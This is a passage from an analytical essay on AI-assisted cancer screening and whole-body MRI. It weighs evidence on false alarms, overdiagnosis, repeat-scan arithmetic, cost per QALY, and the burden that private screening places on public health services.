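Larger trials are under way. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the NHS has begun recruiting for the EDITH trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. Topol mentions trials of 140,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States. If a trial the size of EDITH divided women evenly and found the same 12% fall in interval cancers as MASAI, its confidence interval would run from about 22% fewer to 1% fewer. That would show a reduction, but not how many of the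 extra cancers were harmless.

### Small polyps and lung nodules

Colonoscopy can prevent cancer because doctors remove polyps, small growths in the bowel, a few of which would later become cancerous. AI software can analyse the live video and mark possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as having the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in detecting disease. Lunca, Morarasu and Dimofte (2026), in *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening*, note that doctors differ in how often they find adenomas, the polyps from which most bowel cancers develop. Patients of doctors who find fewer have higher risks of interval cancer and of dying from bowel cancer.

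Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy with 18,232 patients. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44% of patients, compared with 36% without it. They also removed more growths with no potential to become cancer, 0.52 per colonoscopy compared with 0.34. Finding more small adenomas means more follow-up colonoscopies, because guidelines base the follow-up interval partly on the number of adenomas. Mori and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI put an extra 2.9% of patients into intensive surveillance under American guidelines and an extra 1.3% under European ones.

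In 2025, a guideline panel writing in the BMJ suggested that doctors not use AI detection routinely in colonoscopy. This was a weak recommendation, meaning well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently. The panel thought any reduction in cancer was likely to be small and uncertain, while the extra surveillance was a burden. The American Gastroenterological Association reviewed the evidence in the same year and made no recommendation for or against. The trials were too short to measure whether removing more small polyps prevents many cancers.

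AI detection on chest CT has a similar problem, and here the extra false alarms are easier to count. Geppert and colleagues (2024) reviewed 11 studies of AI in lung cancer screening and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. With AI, radiologists identified 3 to 15 percentage points more of the people with cancerous nodules, but wrongly flagged 6 to 8 percentage points more of the people without them. If 0.5% of those screened have cancer, AI would help find 150 to 750 more cancers per million people, but would also send about 60,000 to 80,000 more people without cancer for follow-up scans. Even in the best case, about 80 people would have unnecessary follow-up for each extra cancer found.

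### Searching scans made for another reason

Opportunistic AI screening needs no extra appointment or radiation because it uses scans patients have already had. Topol gives the example of software that can measure calcium in the breast arteries on mammograms. In one study of more than 5,000 women, those with this calcium had a 51% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Finding it could prompt useful treatment, but the link with risk does not show that telling women about the calcium prevents heart attacks.

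PANDA, a Chinese AI tool, searches for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without injected contrast. Doctors rarely look for this cancer on such scans because it is hard to see. Most patients learn they have it too late for surgery. Researchers from Alibaba and several hospitals trained the software on scans from 3,208 patients at one centre. They reported in Nature Medicine in 2023 that it detected pancreatic lesions with 92.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity in 20,530 consecutive hospital patients.

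Pancreatic cancer is so rare that even this specificity would produce mostly false alarms in the general population. About 13 in every 100,000 Americans are diagnosed with it each year. Suppose that 13 of 100,000 people scanned have a detectable cancer, and that PANDA is as accurate for cancer as for lesions in general. It would flag 12 of them, along with 100 people who do not have cancer. The positive predictive value would be

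12 ÷ (12 + 100) = 11%.

If cancer were ten times as common among the people scanned, about 55% of the alarms would be correct. If specificity were 99.5% instead of 99.9%, the share of correct alarms in the general population would fall to about 2%.

Even the 11% may be too high, because the published accuracy counts an alarm about any lesion as correct, including cysts, which are far more common than cancer. PANDA also sorts lesions by type, so doctors could view only suspected cancers, but its sorting mistakes would then matter a great deal.

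A hospital in Ningbo has tried the tool in routine care. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the tool had analysed more than 180,000 scans and helped doctors find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. Some of those patients may have been cured as a result. Overdiagnosis is a smaller concern here than in breast screening, since pancreatic cancer is usually fatal. The greater risks are needless investigation of harmless lesions and surgery on growths that might never have become cancer. Without a comparison group, the hospital's figures can't show how many patients lived longer because of the tool.

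### How AI could reduce the harm

AI could spare many women a false alarm. After Denmark's capital region introduced it, call-backs fell by 20.5% and radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The figures compare periods with and without AI, so other changes may have contributed. Wang and colleagues hope that AI will reduce biopsies of low-suspicion lesions. At one centre, 44.5% of the lesions biopsied were low-suspicion, and only about 9% of these were cancer. But fewer false alarms would not in themselves mean less overdiagnosis.

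Another approach is to use AI to choose who needs a more sensitive test. In ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial, software scored mammograms that radiologists had cleared. Researchers invited women with the highest 6.9% of scores to take part and randomly assigned participants to an MRI scan or no further test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reported 64 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans, almost four times the rate in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. Selecting women this way spares most of those screened the false alarms that come with MRI.

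The trial's later results, published in the Lancet in December 2026, are the best sign so far that AI selection can prevent late diagnoses. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was over five times less common in women who had the MRI. The trial's planned main measure counted interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. It leaves out small harmless cancers found by MRI, so it can't show how much overdiagnosis came with the benefit.

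Selecting people by risk can also fail if the software predicts the wrong thing. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* warns that some breast cancer risk tools do not distinguish DCIS from invasive cancer. Such a tool could send women for extra scans because they are likely to develop a harmless lesion. Predicting the risk of an aggressive cancer would be better, but that requires different training labels.

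Some researchers have tried to supply better labels. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* trained software on prostate MRI scans with several kinds of label. In one typical patient, only the version trained on detailed maps of the removed tissue separated the aggressive and slow-growing parts of the tumour. The other versions marked the whole lesion as aggressive. Such labels could help doctors decide whom to treat, but they describe how a cancer looks under a microscope, not how it would have developed without treatment.

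No trial has yet shown that an AI reader reduces overdiagnosis. Even software that perfectly predicted how a tumour would grow could prevent only some overdiagnosis. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites an American estimate that 15% of breast cancers found by screening every two years are overdiagnosed. About a third of these would never have progressed. The other two-thirds were growing, but the women would have died of something else before the cancer became noticeable. To avoid diagnosing these growing cancers, doctors would also need to know how long each woman was likely to live.

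## Whether repeat scans and personal baselines remove false alarms

Supporters of frequent scanning think many false alarms come from judging a person on a single scan. Shaywitz and colleagues base their case partly on a mathematical result about repeated tests. The result is correct, but it depends on an assumption that often fails when doctors scan the same person again.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

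Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, works out how likely a person is to have a disease after several positive results in a row. After *n* positive results,

positive predictive value = *p*·*a*^*n* ÷ [*p*·*a*^*n* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)^*n*],

where *p* is the prevalence of the disease, *a* is the test's sensitivity and *b* is its specificity. Take a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity. One positive result is right about 9% of the time, but two in a row are right about 91% of the time.

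The jump is easier to follow in odds, because each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by *a* ÷ (1 − *b*), which is 99 for this test. The odds start at 1:999, rise to 99:999 after one positive result and reach 9,801:999 after two.

A weaker test needs more repeats. If a scan has 90% sensitivity and specificity for a cancer that 1% of people have, it takes four positive results in a row to be at least 95% sure that someone has the cancer. Requiring four positives would also miss about a third of cancers, because the chance of the scan detecting a cancer all four times is only 66% (0.9^4).

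### Errors that come back

The formula holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that a healthy person who has had one false alarm is no more likely than other healthy people to have another. That is a reasonable assumption if the first alarm was caused by the person moving in the scanner, but not if it was caused by a harmless lump that looks like cancer, because the lump will still be there at the next scan.

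Suppose the 99% test screens 10,000 people and wrongly flags 100 of them, and that half of these false alarms come from lumps that look suspicious on every scan. A second scan flags the 50 people with such lumps again but clears nearly all of the other 50. Roughly 60 people then have two positive results. Just under ten of them, or about 16%, have the disease, and a third scan would barely change that percentage.

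| Positive results in a row | PPV if all errors are independent | PPV if half the false alarms recur every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 16% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 16% |

Half is close to the share of false alarms that recurred in one set of real results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for 1,309 patients in Oxford who twice took a stool test that looks for traces of blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The first test wrongly flagged 129 people. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 11 of them would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Cancer was present in 6.5% of people whose first test was positive and in 11% of those with two positives (eight of 71). These patients had symptoms, and blood in the stool has many harmless causes, so the share of false alarms that recur could be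 different for scans. Still, a lump seems at least as likely as bleeding to be present at a second test.

Balayla also warns that repeating the same test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it, may not give an independent result. A different kind of test, if one exists, is a more reliable second step.

### What growth adds

A second scan is more useful if radiologists measure how the lump has changed instead of asking again whether it looks suspicious. The NELSON lung screening trial did this with doubling time, the number of days a nodule would take to double in volume:

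doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln(later volume ÷ earlier volume).

*Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules of Australia's lung screening programme and gives the NELSON trial's results for growing nodules about six to eight millimetres across.

| Doubling time | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| 400 days or less | 9.9% |
| 400 to 600 days | 4% |
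| More than 600 days | 0.8% |

Nodule growth adds information about cancer risk, since the fastest-growing group had 12 times the cancer rate of the slowest. But about nine in ten of the fastest-growing nodules were not cancer. A change from a person's own baseline can justify another test, but it is not enough for a diagnosis.

Growth is also hard to measure over short periods. Two scans of an unchanged nodule can give noticeably different volumes, so many programmes ignore changes of less than 25%. For an eight-millimetre nodule, a 25% increase in volume adds only about 0.6 millimetres to its width. A nodule that takes longer than about 280 days to double in volume will not reach this threshold within three months. McCusker and colleagues cite a study of 76 lung cancers found by screening, in which only 7% had measurably grown after three months. An unchanged scan at three months is therefore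 only weak reassurance.

The lung trials also show that false alarms can become less common when people have the same scan every year. Shaywitz and colleagues point out that the false-positive rate in the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) fell from 26.3% in the first round to 15.9% in the third. They omit the second round, for which *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening* reports a rate of about 27%. The rate fell only in the third round, when the trial's rules let radiologists clear nodules that had not changed since the first round. Rates fell sooner in other trials, including a Danish one where the rate dropped from 7.9% to 1.7% by the second round.

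Later scans also produce new findings. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* reports that 5–7% of NELSON participants had a new solid nodule at a follow-up scan. Radiologists cannot dismiss these, because a new nodule is more likely to be cancer than an old one of the same size. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each additional scan. NELSON's false-positive rate had fallen to 3.9% by its last round, but someone who had ten more scans at that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, or less if false alarms tended to recur in the same people.

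All these figures come from CT, which shows small lung nodules much more clearly than MRI. To judge growth on whole-body MRI, a company would need separate rules for the liver, the kidneys and every other organ, based on years of follow-up of people with lumps in those organs.

### Earlier scans as context for AI

The prostate model from Sodickson's group is the most direct test of AI with a personal baseline. It estimates a patient's risk from the latest visit, then adjusts the estimate using earlier scans and other records. The table, based on figures from Umapathy and colleagues, shows the share of patients without significant cancer whom the model wrongly flagged.

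| Information the model used | Cancer at the time of the visit | Cancer within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | 51% | 64% |
| With up to three earlier scans | 33% | – |
| With earlier scans and clinical data | 24% | 9% |

These are large improvements, and the model kept its high sensitivity. However, they come from the past records of prostate MRI patients at one centre. Few of these patients can have had a long series of scans, because the 28,342 patients had only 39,013 scans in total. If each had at least one, no more than about one in eight can have had three scans before their latest. Patients who keep returning for scans also probably differ from those who come once.

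The way doctors choose patients for biopsy could also make the model look more accurate than it is. A man with reassuring earlier scans is less likely to have a biopsy, so doctors are less likely to find a cancer if he has one. If the records then count him as healthy, a low-risk prediction based on those scans will seem correct.

Even a 24% false-positive rate is far too high for screening healthy people. Suppose 2% of a group have significant prostate cancer and the model finds 90% of them. Cutting the false-positive rate from 51% to 24% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 3.5% to 7%. The 9% rate for five-year risk would raise it to about 17%, if the rate were the same in such a group.

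Radiologists already look at earlier scans, so the fairest comparison is between the AI and a radiologist who has the same images. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence in identifying progression of prostate cancer*, a review, describes two small studies of men being monitored for prostate cancer. Both reported AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. In one study, an AI that used a series of scans and blood tests from 76 patients scored 0.86, while a standard scale that radiologists use to grade change scored 0.84. In the other, adding earlier scans and clinical data raised an AI's score from 0.81 to 0.86, while radiologists scored 0.69. Only 78 patients in that study had a series of scans, so it is too early to say how much AI adds to a radiologist's own comparison with earlier scans.

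Shaywitz and colleagues want researchers to test the New York model on patients elsewhere. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan a related test in London of whether clinical information helps AI find significant prostate cancer on MRI.

The British ovarian screening trial tested personal baselines on a much larger scale, using a blood test. The blood test led to fewer unnecessary operations than yearly ultrasound did (about 14 per 10,000 screens compared with 50). This supports the claim that baselines reduce false alarms, though the test did not clearly reduce deaths.

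### Old information and new information in prostate testing

PSA velocity, the speed at which a man's PSA level rises, added little to what doctors learned from the level alone, although prostate specialists had hoped it would separate dangerous cancers from harmless causes of a high reading. *Biomarkers for prostate cancer* describes a study of 4,907 screened men in which velocity and level had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Doctors who knew a man's level could largely predict his velocity, so measuring velocity did not significantly improve their forecasts. Velocity also added little or nothing in two large American trials, according to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*.

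PSA readings also fluctuate. In *4Kscore as a Pre-MRI Reflex Test*, Möller, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) studied 555 Swedish men whose PSA at screening was between 1.8 and 3 nanograms per millilitre. When the men gave another blood sample at their MRI appointment, 220 had a level outside that range. A baseline built on one or two such readings would be unreliable.

A more careful analysis can extract some useful information from past readings. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Trends Predict the Probability of Prostate Cancer* used records of American veterans and separated steady growth in PSA from the background level that a healthy prostate produces. The growth rate helped to predict cancer, but mainly in men whose readings fluctuated little. All the men had undergone a biopsy, so the result may not apply to men whose doctors do not suspect cancer.

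PSA velocity also looked useful in men whose doctors were already monitoring their prostate cancer. In *Four‐year outcomes from a multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)‐based active surveillance programme*, a rapid rise in PSA identified eight of the nine men with no visible tumour on MRI who later had surgery or other radical treatment. However, nine men is a very small sample, and doctors may have chosen treatment partly because PSA was rising.

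A test that measures something different can be more helpful than another PSA reading. The 4Kscore combines a man's age with his blood levels of four related proteins, including two forms of PSA that the ordinary test does not measure separately. It needs no earlier results and no AI. In *Performance of 4Kscore as a Reflex Test to Prostate-specific Antigen*, Josefsson, Månsson and colleagues (2024) calculated the score for 571 men with a raised PSA in the Göteborg-2 screening trial in Sweden, then estimated what would have happened if only men with a score of at least 7.5% had gone on to MRI.

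| Per 1,000 men with raised PSA | MRI for everyone | MRI only after a high 4Kscore |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | 1,000 | 592 |
| Biopsies | 342 | 247 |
| Low-grade cancers found | 100 | 77 |
| More serious cancers found | 95 | 91 |

That is 41% fewer scans and 28% fewer biopsies, but it delays the diagnosis of 4% of the more serious cancers. The 4% is based on only two of 54 men, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 13%.

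The same cutoff did much worse in the men with lower PSA whom Möller and colleagues studied. It would have avoided 71% of MRI scans but missed 12 of the 27 more serious cancers. Men with PSA this low would not normally have had an MRI, so the score could still bring some diagnoses forward. But a company could not assume that a cutoff that works well in one group would also work in customers with no raised PSA.

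Doctors could also reduce biopsies by raising the PSA threshold, so a new test has to avoid more biopsies than that would. Shaywitz and colleagues cite an analysis of Stockholm-3, another test that adds information to PSA. If doctors accepted finding 10% fewer of the more serious cancers, Stockholm-3 would avoid 33% of biopsies, while a higher PSA threshold would avoid 14%. The difference of 19 percentage points comes from the added information.

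### Fewer false alarms do not mean less overdiagnosis

Repeating a scan only confirms a harmless cancer, because the first result was correct. Two positive results may make doctors 91% sure that a person has cancer, but no surer that it would ever cause harm. Each extra scan also gives doctors another chance to find a harmless cancer that the last one missed.

Additional information can reduce overdiagnosis if it leads doctors to stop investigating. With the 4Kscore, 23 fewer men per 1,000 in the Göteborg-2 trial would have learned that they had a low-grade prostate cancer. Most of those men would probably have lost nothing by not knowing, though some of the cancers may need treatment later.

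Growth rates also help, because a cancer that grows slowly enough will never harm the patient. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon* notes that some lung cancers take up to 1,346 days to double in volume. At that pace, an eight-millimetre tumour would need about 21 years to reach three centimetres, so a person of 75 might reasonably leave it alone.

Screening programmes have reasons to act on slower growth. Researchers often use a volume doubling time of 400 days to separate dangerous nodules from harmless ones, but the Australian programme chose 600 days to miss fewer slow-growing cancers. It also refers people whose nodules grow even more slowly if the growth continues over more than one interval between scans. This is sensible for a programme that may not scan someone again for two years, but it will probably lead to more overdiagnosis.

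The best evidence that doctors can safely watch small cancers comes from studies of active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a cancer and treat it only if it progresses. At Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, doctors followed 1,235 people with thyroid cancers no more than a centimetre across. They estimated that about 8% of the tumours would grow by at least three millimetres within ten years and that about 4% of patients would have cancer in new lymph nodes. None of the patients died of thyroid cancer. The results would be useful to anyone diagnosed with such a cancer after a whole-body scan, but although surveillance can prevent overtreatment, any overdiagnosis has already happened by the time it begins.

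Small kidney masses usually grow slowly as well. In a 2012 pooled analysis of 880 patients under surveillance, cancer had spread in 18 (2%). It had not spread in any patient whose mass stayed the same size. Many of the masses were never biopsied, so some were not cancer, which makes surveillance look safer than it would be for confirmed cancers. Growth also does not reliably show which masses are malignant, because benign ones often grow at a similar rate.

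### What waiting costs

Waiting for a repeat scan is riskier when a lump is a fast-growing cancer. Lung cancers take about 100 days on average to double in volume, but the range is wide. The table shows how wide an eight-millimetre tumour would become if it kept growing at a constant rate.

| Doubling time | Width after three months | Width after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 12 mm | 43 mm |
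| 100 days | 10 mm | 19 mm |
| 400 days | 8.4 mm | 10 mm |

After three months, radiologists could recognise growth in the two faster tumours but not in the slowest. After a year they could recognise it in all three, but by then the fastest might have become incurable. No single interval suits every tumour, which is a problem for a company that offers everyone the same yearly scan. The kidney lesion at Weill Cornell that grew from 2.1 to 3.6 centimetres in a year doubled in volume about every five months.

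The Australian programme deals with this by setting the interval based on risk, as Brims and colleagues' guide does. But it repeats the scan after three months only for people with a 10–30% chance of cancer. Those with a 6–10% chance wait six months, partly because their nodules tend to be too small to show growth sooner.

Delaying treatment can give even a usually slow-growing cancer time to spread. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men with prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years, only 2–3% of each group had died of the disease, but it had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men and in about 5% of the others. Many men would accept that risk to avoid or delay the side effects of treatment.

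Scanning everyone more often would catch some fast-growing cancers sooner, but there is little evidence that people at low risk need it. In the Italian MILD trial, people whose first lung scan was clear did about as well with scans every two years as with yearly ones, and the two-yearly group had 38% fewer scans. Each group had only about 1,150 people, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. In a later international study that McCusker and colleagues cite, only eight of the 3,381 people with a very low estimated risk after their first scan developed lung cancer within two years. For most people in these programmes, the first scan was a reason to wait longer for the next, which is hard to reconcile with Midjourney's plan for a billion scans a month.

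## Whether the benefits could outweigh the costs

Nobody has measured how much a whole-body scan improves health, so any estimate of its value depends on assumptions. Scott Alexander published a full set of assumptions in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, so readers can change one number at a time and see how much the estimate changes.

### Alexander's estimate

Alexander imagines 1,000 people who feel well and have a whole-body MRI. The scan clears 680 of them, 300 have a mildly concerning finding that needs follow-up, and 20 have a biopsy at once. Ten of the biopsies reveal serious disease, and four of those ten people live longer or healthier lives because doctors found it early. Years of follow-up among the 300 help another four. The eight people who benefit gain four QALYs each on average, or 32 in total.

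| | Number | Cost each | Total cost | Patients' time | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2.0 million | 3,000 hours | – |
| Follow-ups | 300 | $2,000 | $0.6 million | 3,000 hours | 4.5 |
| Biopsies | 20 | $5,000 | $0.1 million | 200 hours | 1 |
| Total | | | $2.7 million | 6,200 hours | 5.5 |

Alexander rounds the lost health down to 5 QALYs and deducts 2 more for the patients' time. That leaves 25 QALYs for $2.7 million, or $108,000 per QALY. American health economists often treat $100,000 per QALY as the limit of good value, and some accept $150,000, so the scan is borderline.

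He calls the inputs order-of-magnitude guesses. Most came from conversations with an AI research tool that drew on published studies, and he suspects its figures for the cost of false positives are too low. He also assumes, "very optimistically", that knowing about a harmless cancer will not harm the person who has it and that doctors can tell which cancers to treat.

### Which assumptions matter most

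| Change to the estimate | Net QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $2.7 million | $108,000 |
| 4 people benefit instead of 8 | 9 | $2.7 million | $300,000 |
| A scan costs $100 instead of $2,000 | 25 | $0.8 million | $32,000 |
| 4 people benefit and a scan costs $100 | 9 | $0.8 million | $89,000 |
| Doctors treat 3 overdiagnosed people | 22 | $2.85 million | $130,000 |
| All three changes | 6 | $0.95 million | $158,000 |

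The last two rows use made-up figures for overtreatment. In them, three of the ten people with serious disease have a cancer that would never have harmed them, and each of the three is treated at a cost of $50,000 and loses one QALY to side effects. If only four people benefited and the three overtreated people lost three QALYs each, the scans would produce no net gain in health.

A lower price can make a scan good value only if the scan does more good than harm. Alexander estimates that follow-up, biopsies and lost time take away 7 QALYs per 1,000 people, so the scan has to help about two people to offset this loss. The net effect therefore depends on how many people benefit, how much they gain and how much health others lose to overtreatment.

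Trials of other screening tests suggest that eight in 1,000 is optimistic. The three CT scans in the National Lung Screening Trial prevented about three lung cancer deaths per 1,000 heavy smokers. The numbers are not directly comparable, because a whole-body scan covers more organs and people can benefit without avoiding death. But if scans find about 16 cancers per 1,000 people, as da Fonseca's pooled studies suggest, half of those patients would have to benefit to reach eight in 1,000. The ovarian trial and the Korean thyroid scans both found many cancers without clearly reducing deaths.

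Whether patients should ignore doubtful findings depends heavily on how many people the 300 follow-ups help. Alexander's numbers assume they help four, which makes them good value at about $57,000 per QALY. Skipping them would raise the cost of the whole programme to $150,000 per QALY. If they helped only one person, they would do more harm than good, and patients would be better off ignoring all 300 findings even if follow-up were free.

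Repeat scans are harder to justify. If a second scan a year later helped two people per 1,000 and caused half as many follow-ups and biopsies as the first, it would cost about $630,000 per QALY, or $120,000 with a $100 scan. Alexander also thinks ultrasound, which Midjourney's scanner uses, would find only about half as many cancers as MRI. If people used the scanner in place of MRI, doctors might find fewer cancers than they do now.

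### Estimates from people who offer the scans

Kierans and colleagues, who run Weill Cornell's self-pay programme, worked backwards from the $100,000 limit. They assumed $1,000 for a scan, $300 per person for follow-up and a gain of 3.83 QALYs for each cancer that the scan catches at an earlier stage. The scan would then be worth its cost if it helped 0.327% of people, or about three in 1,000. If only half of the cancers found were caught at an earlier stage, the scan would need to find cancer in 0.63% of people, and if only a quarter were, in 1.17%. (Their article prints these two percentages in the wrong order.)

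Studies have found cancer in 1.1–2.2% of people, so the scan appears to meet the threshold or come close. However, the figure of 3.83 QALYs comes from a study of a multi-cancer blood test, and Kierans and colleagues warn that MRI probably achieves less, because the tumours it shows are typically larger and may already be at a later stage. The inputs they list also leave out any health lost to follow-up or overtreatment. The price they use is also lower than the $2,499 that Prenuvo charges, according to MedCity News. At that price, by the same method, about seven people in 1,000 would have to benefit, which is between a third and two-thirds of those in whom the scans find cancer.

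Prenuvo has a more favourable estimate. *Clinical and Economic Outcomes of Whole-Body MRI Screening*, by Exuzides, Fowler and colleagues, models a company with 100,000 employees that pays for one scan for everyone aged 50 and over. It predicts 222 fewer diagnoses of late-stage cancer or advanced liver disease, a fall of 25%, along with 840 extra years of life and a 90% return on the employer's money. The researchers presented the model at a conference in Vienna in November 2026. Four of the seven work for Prenuvo and three for the consultancy Analysis Group.

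The gain is about 3.8 years for each late diagnosis avoided, close to Alexander's estimate of four. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from how they treat savings. Exuzides and colleagues count lower direct and indirect costs when doctors find disease early, while Alexander assumes no savings. Some savings are plausible, because late-stage cancer is expensive to treat.

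But Prenuvo's model assumes the benefit that critics dispute. In the model, scans move diagnoses to earlier stages, and each patient's health and costs then depend on the stage at diagnosis. A patient whose tumour is caught early is therefore assumed to do as well as other early-stage patients, even if the tumour is unusually aggressive. A similar model of Galleri testing predicted much better results than the English trial found. Even in Prenuvo's model, scanning every three years lowers the return to 39.6%, although it nearly doubles the number of late diagnoses avoided.

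There appears to be no independent cost-effectiveness study of whole-body MRI in healthy people. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) notes that none of the studies in da Fonseca's meta-analysis included a formal cost-effectiveness analysis.

### What follow-up has cost

Schmidt, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) measured follow-up costs more directly in *Effects of whole-body MRI on outpatient health service costs*, using German insurance records to compare 2,969 people who had a whole-body MRI for research with 2,050 who did not. Over two years, outpatient care cost €295 more for each person scanned (95% confidence interval €134 to €456), an increase of 11.6%. The extra cost was higher in the second year than in the first, so it was not limited to tests done soon after the scan.

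The German figure leaves out hospital stays and medication, and the researchers told participants only about selected findings. A commercial scan with a full report could easily lead to more spending. Participants also chose whether to have the MRI, and the statistical correction could account only for differences the researchers had recorded.

| Test | Extra cost per person tested |
|---|---|
| CT scan of the colon, United States | $100–250, before any treatment |
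| Abdominal CT, Switzerland | $222 |
| Whole-body MRI, Germany | €295 over two years, outpatient care only |
| Whole-body MRI, Alexander's assumption | $700 |
| Breast MRI compared with mammography, United States | $1,404 |

The colon figure comes from Kierans and colleagues and the breast figure from Wang and colleagues. The Swiss figure, from *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, shows how a few expensive cases can dominate an average. One person's liver lesion led to repeated scans, hospital stays and surgery, which accounted for $39,774 of the $50,836 spent on the whole group. If follow-up cost twice what Alexander assumes, his estimate would rise from $108,000 to $136,000 per QALY, a much smaller increase than if half as many people benefited.

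### Who pays after a private scan

Alexander also works out the value of a scan for a buyer so rich that money does not matter. On average, this buyer gains 0.024 QALYs, or about 210 hours of healthy life, and spends 6.2 hours on scans and appointments. Alexander thinks this buyer could reasonably get the scan if they can avoid excessive worry and needless treatment. The calculation leaves out any spending by others on the buyer's follow-up.

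In the United States, patients usually pay for the scan themselves, but Kierans and colleagues report that their insurance typically pays for investigating the findings. For most people over 65, that insurance is Medicare, a public programme. Fred Hutch and its partner UW Medicine do not offer whole-body scans, and their radiologists will not officially reinterpret scans from elsewhere, so a patient who seeks help there may need new images of the same organ.

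British guidance says that the NHS should never subsidise private care, but this is hard to apply to screening. A patient who has paid for a private consultation can move to the NHS for treatment and join the waiting list in the same position as if the NHS had provided the consultation. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC updates info on how commercial screening tests differ* (2024) warns that companies often sell only the test and leave customers to find follow-up themselves. The RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, wants companies to organise and pay for follow-up (*Screening position statement*, 2019).

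Patients often take private screening results to their family doctors. In a 2018 poll of 500 doctors cited by the Royal College of General Practitioners, 91% had seen an NHS patient who wanted to discuss a private screening result. Three-quarters of these discussions led to further NHS care, such as blood tests or scans, and doctors thought only 13% were a reasonable use of NHS resources. The poll recruited doctors through social media, so those annoyed by private screening may have been more likely to answer.

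Tom Holdsworth, a family doctor in Sheffield, told Pulse about a young patient whose private check had found traces of blood in the urine. A series of NHS tests found nothing wrong. Holdsworth called the arrangement "privatised profit but socialised risk". The total cost to the NHS is unknown. *Commercial imaging screening tests* (McCartney, 2026) argues that handing results to family doctors leaves fewer appointments for people who are unwell, but acknowledges that there has been little research on the size of the effect. McCartney was also the lead author of the RCGP statement.

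This way of paying is unfair if the scans work, because people who cannot afford one still help pay for other people's follow-up through taxes or insurance premiums. Kierans and colleagues suggest that if trials show a benefit, subsidies and mobile scanners could widen access. A mobile MRI service in Spain has done more than 279,000 scans in rural and remote areas over 18 years. Guniganti and Kierans see self-payment as an early phase that may end for selected groups if the scans prove worthwhile. But wider access is fairer only if the scans help. In South Korea, richer people had more thyroid scans and also more complications from thyroid surgery.

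### Doctors, scanners and patients already waiting

If 1% of American adults, about 2.6 million people, had a whole-body MRI, Alexander's rates would mean 780,000 follow-ups and 52,000 biopsies. These would cost about $1.8 billion, on top of $5.2 billion for the scans. Wang and colleagues estimate that false positives and overdiagnosis from American mammography cost about $4 billion a year. On Alexander's assumptions, nearly 21,000 people would benefit from the MRI scans, so the follow-ups and biopsies would be wasteful only if his estimate of the benefit is badly wrong.

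American radiologists already take longer to read scans than they used to. The time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27% in 2024, according to a study of 2.9 million Medicare scans reported by Imaging Technology News (2026). It has risen 177% since 2014, with nearly all of the increase coming after 2022. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* adds that the 2024 rise was 49.1% for ultrasound, a common follow-up test, but only 4.5% for MRI.

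The delays are shorter than the percentages suggest. In an earlier version of the study, described in HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026), the average wait for a reading was 0.109 days, or less than three hours. The effect has been largest for poorer patients, according to PhillyVoice's *Wait times for medical imaging results have doubled amid a radiologist shortage* (2026). The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a government projection that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038.

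Britain has much less room for extra work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and that the gap will reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Biopsies could be a particular bottleneck. The shortfall is 27% among interventional radiologists, who carry out biopsies and other scan-guided procedures, and 86% of the heads of radiology departments said staff shortages had delayed or cancelled such procedures in the past year. The college represents radiologists and is campaigning for more of them, but every department answered its survey.

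Patients with symptoms already face delays in diagnosis and treatment. In England in 2025, 940,900 scan results missed the one-month target, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’*. 69% of cancer patients started treatment within 62 days of referral, against a target of 85%. Nobody has shown how much private screening adds to these delays, and it may currently add very little. A large increase in scanning would matter more, because a person with a harmless spot on the liver and one with unexplained weight loss may need the same scanner and radiologist.

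### Whether AI could make room

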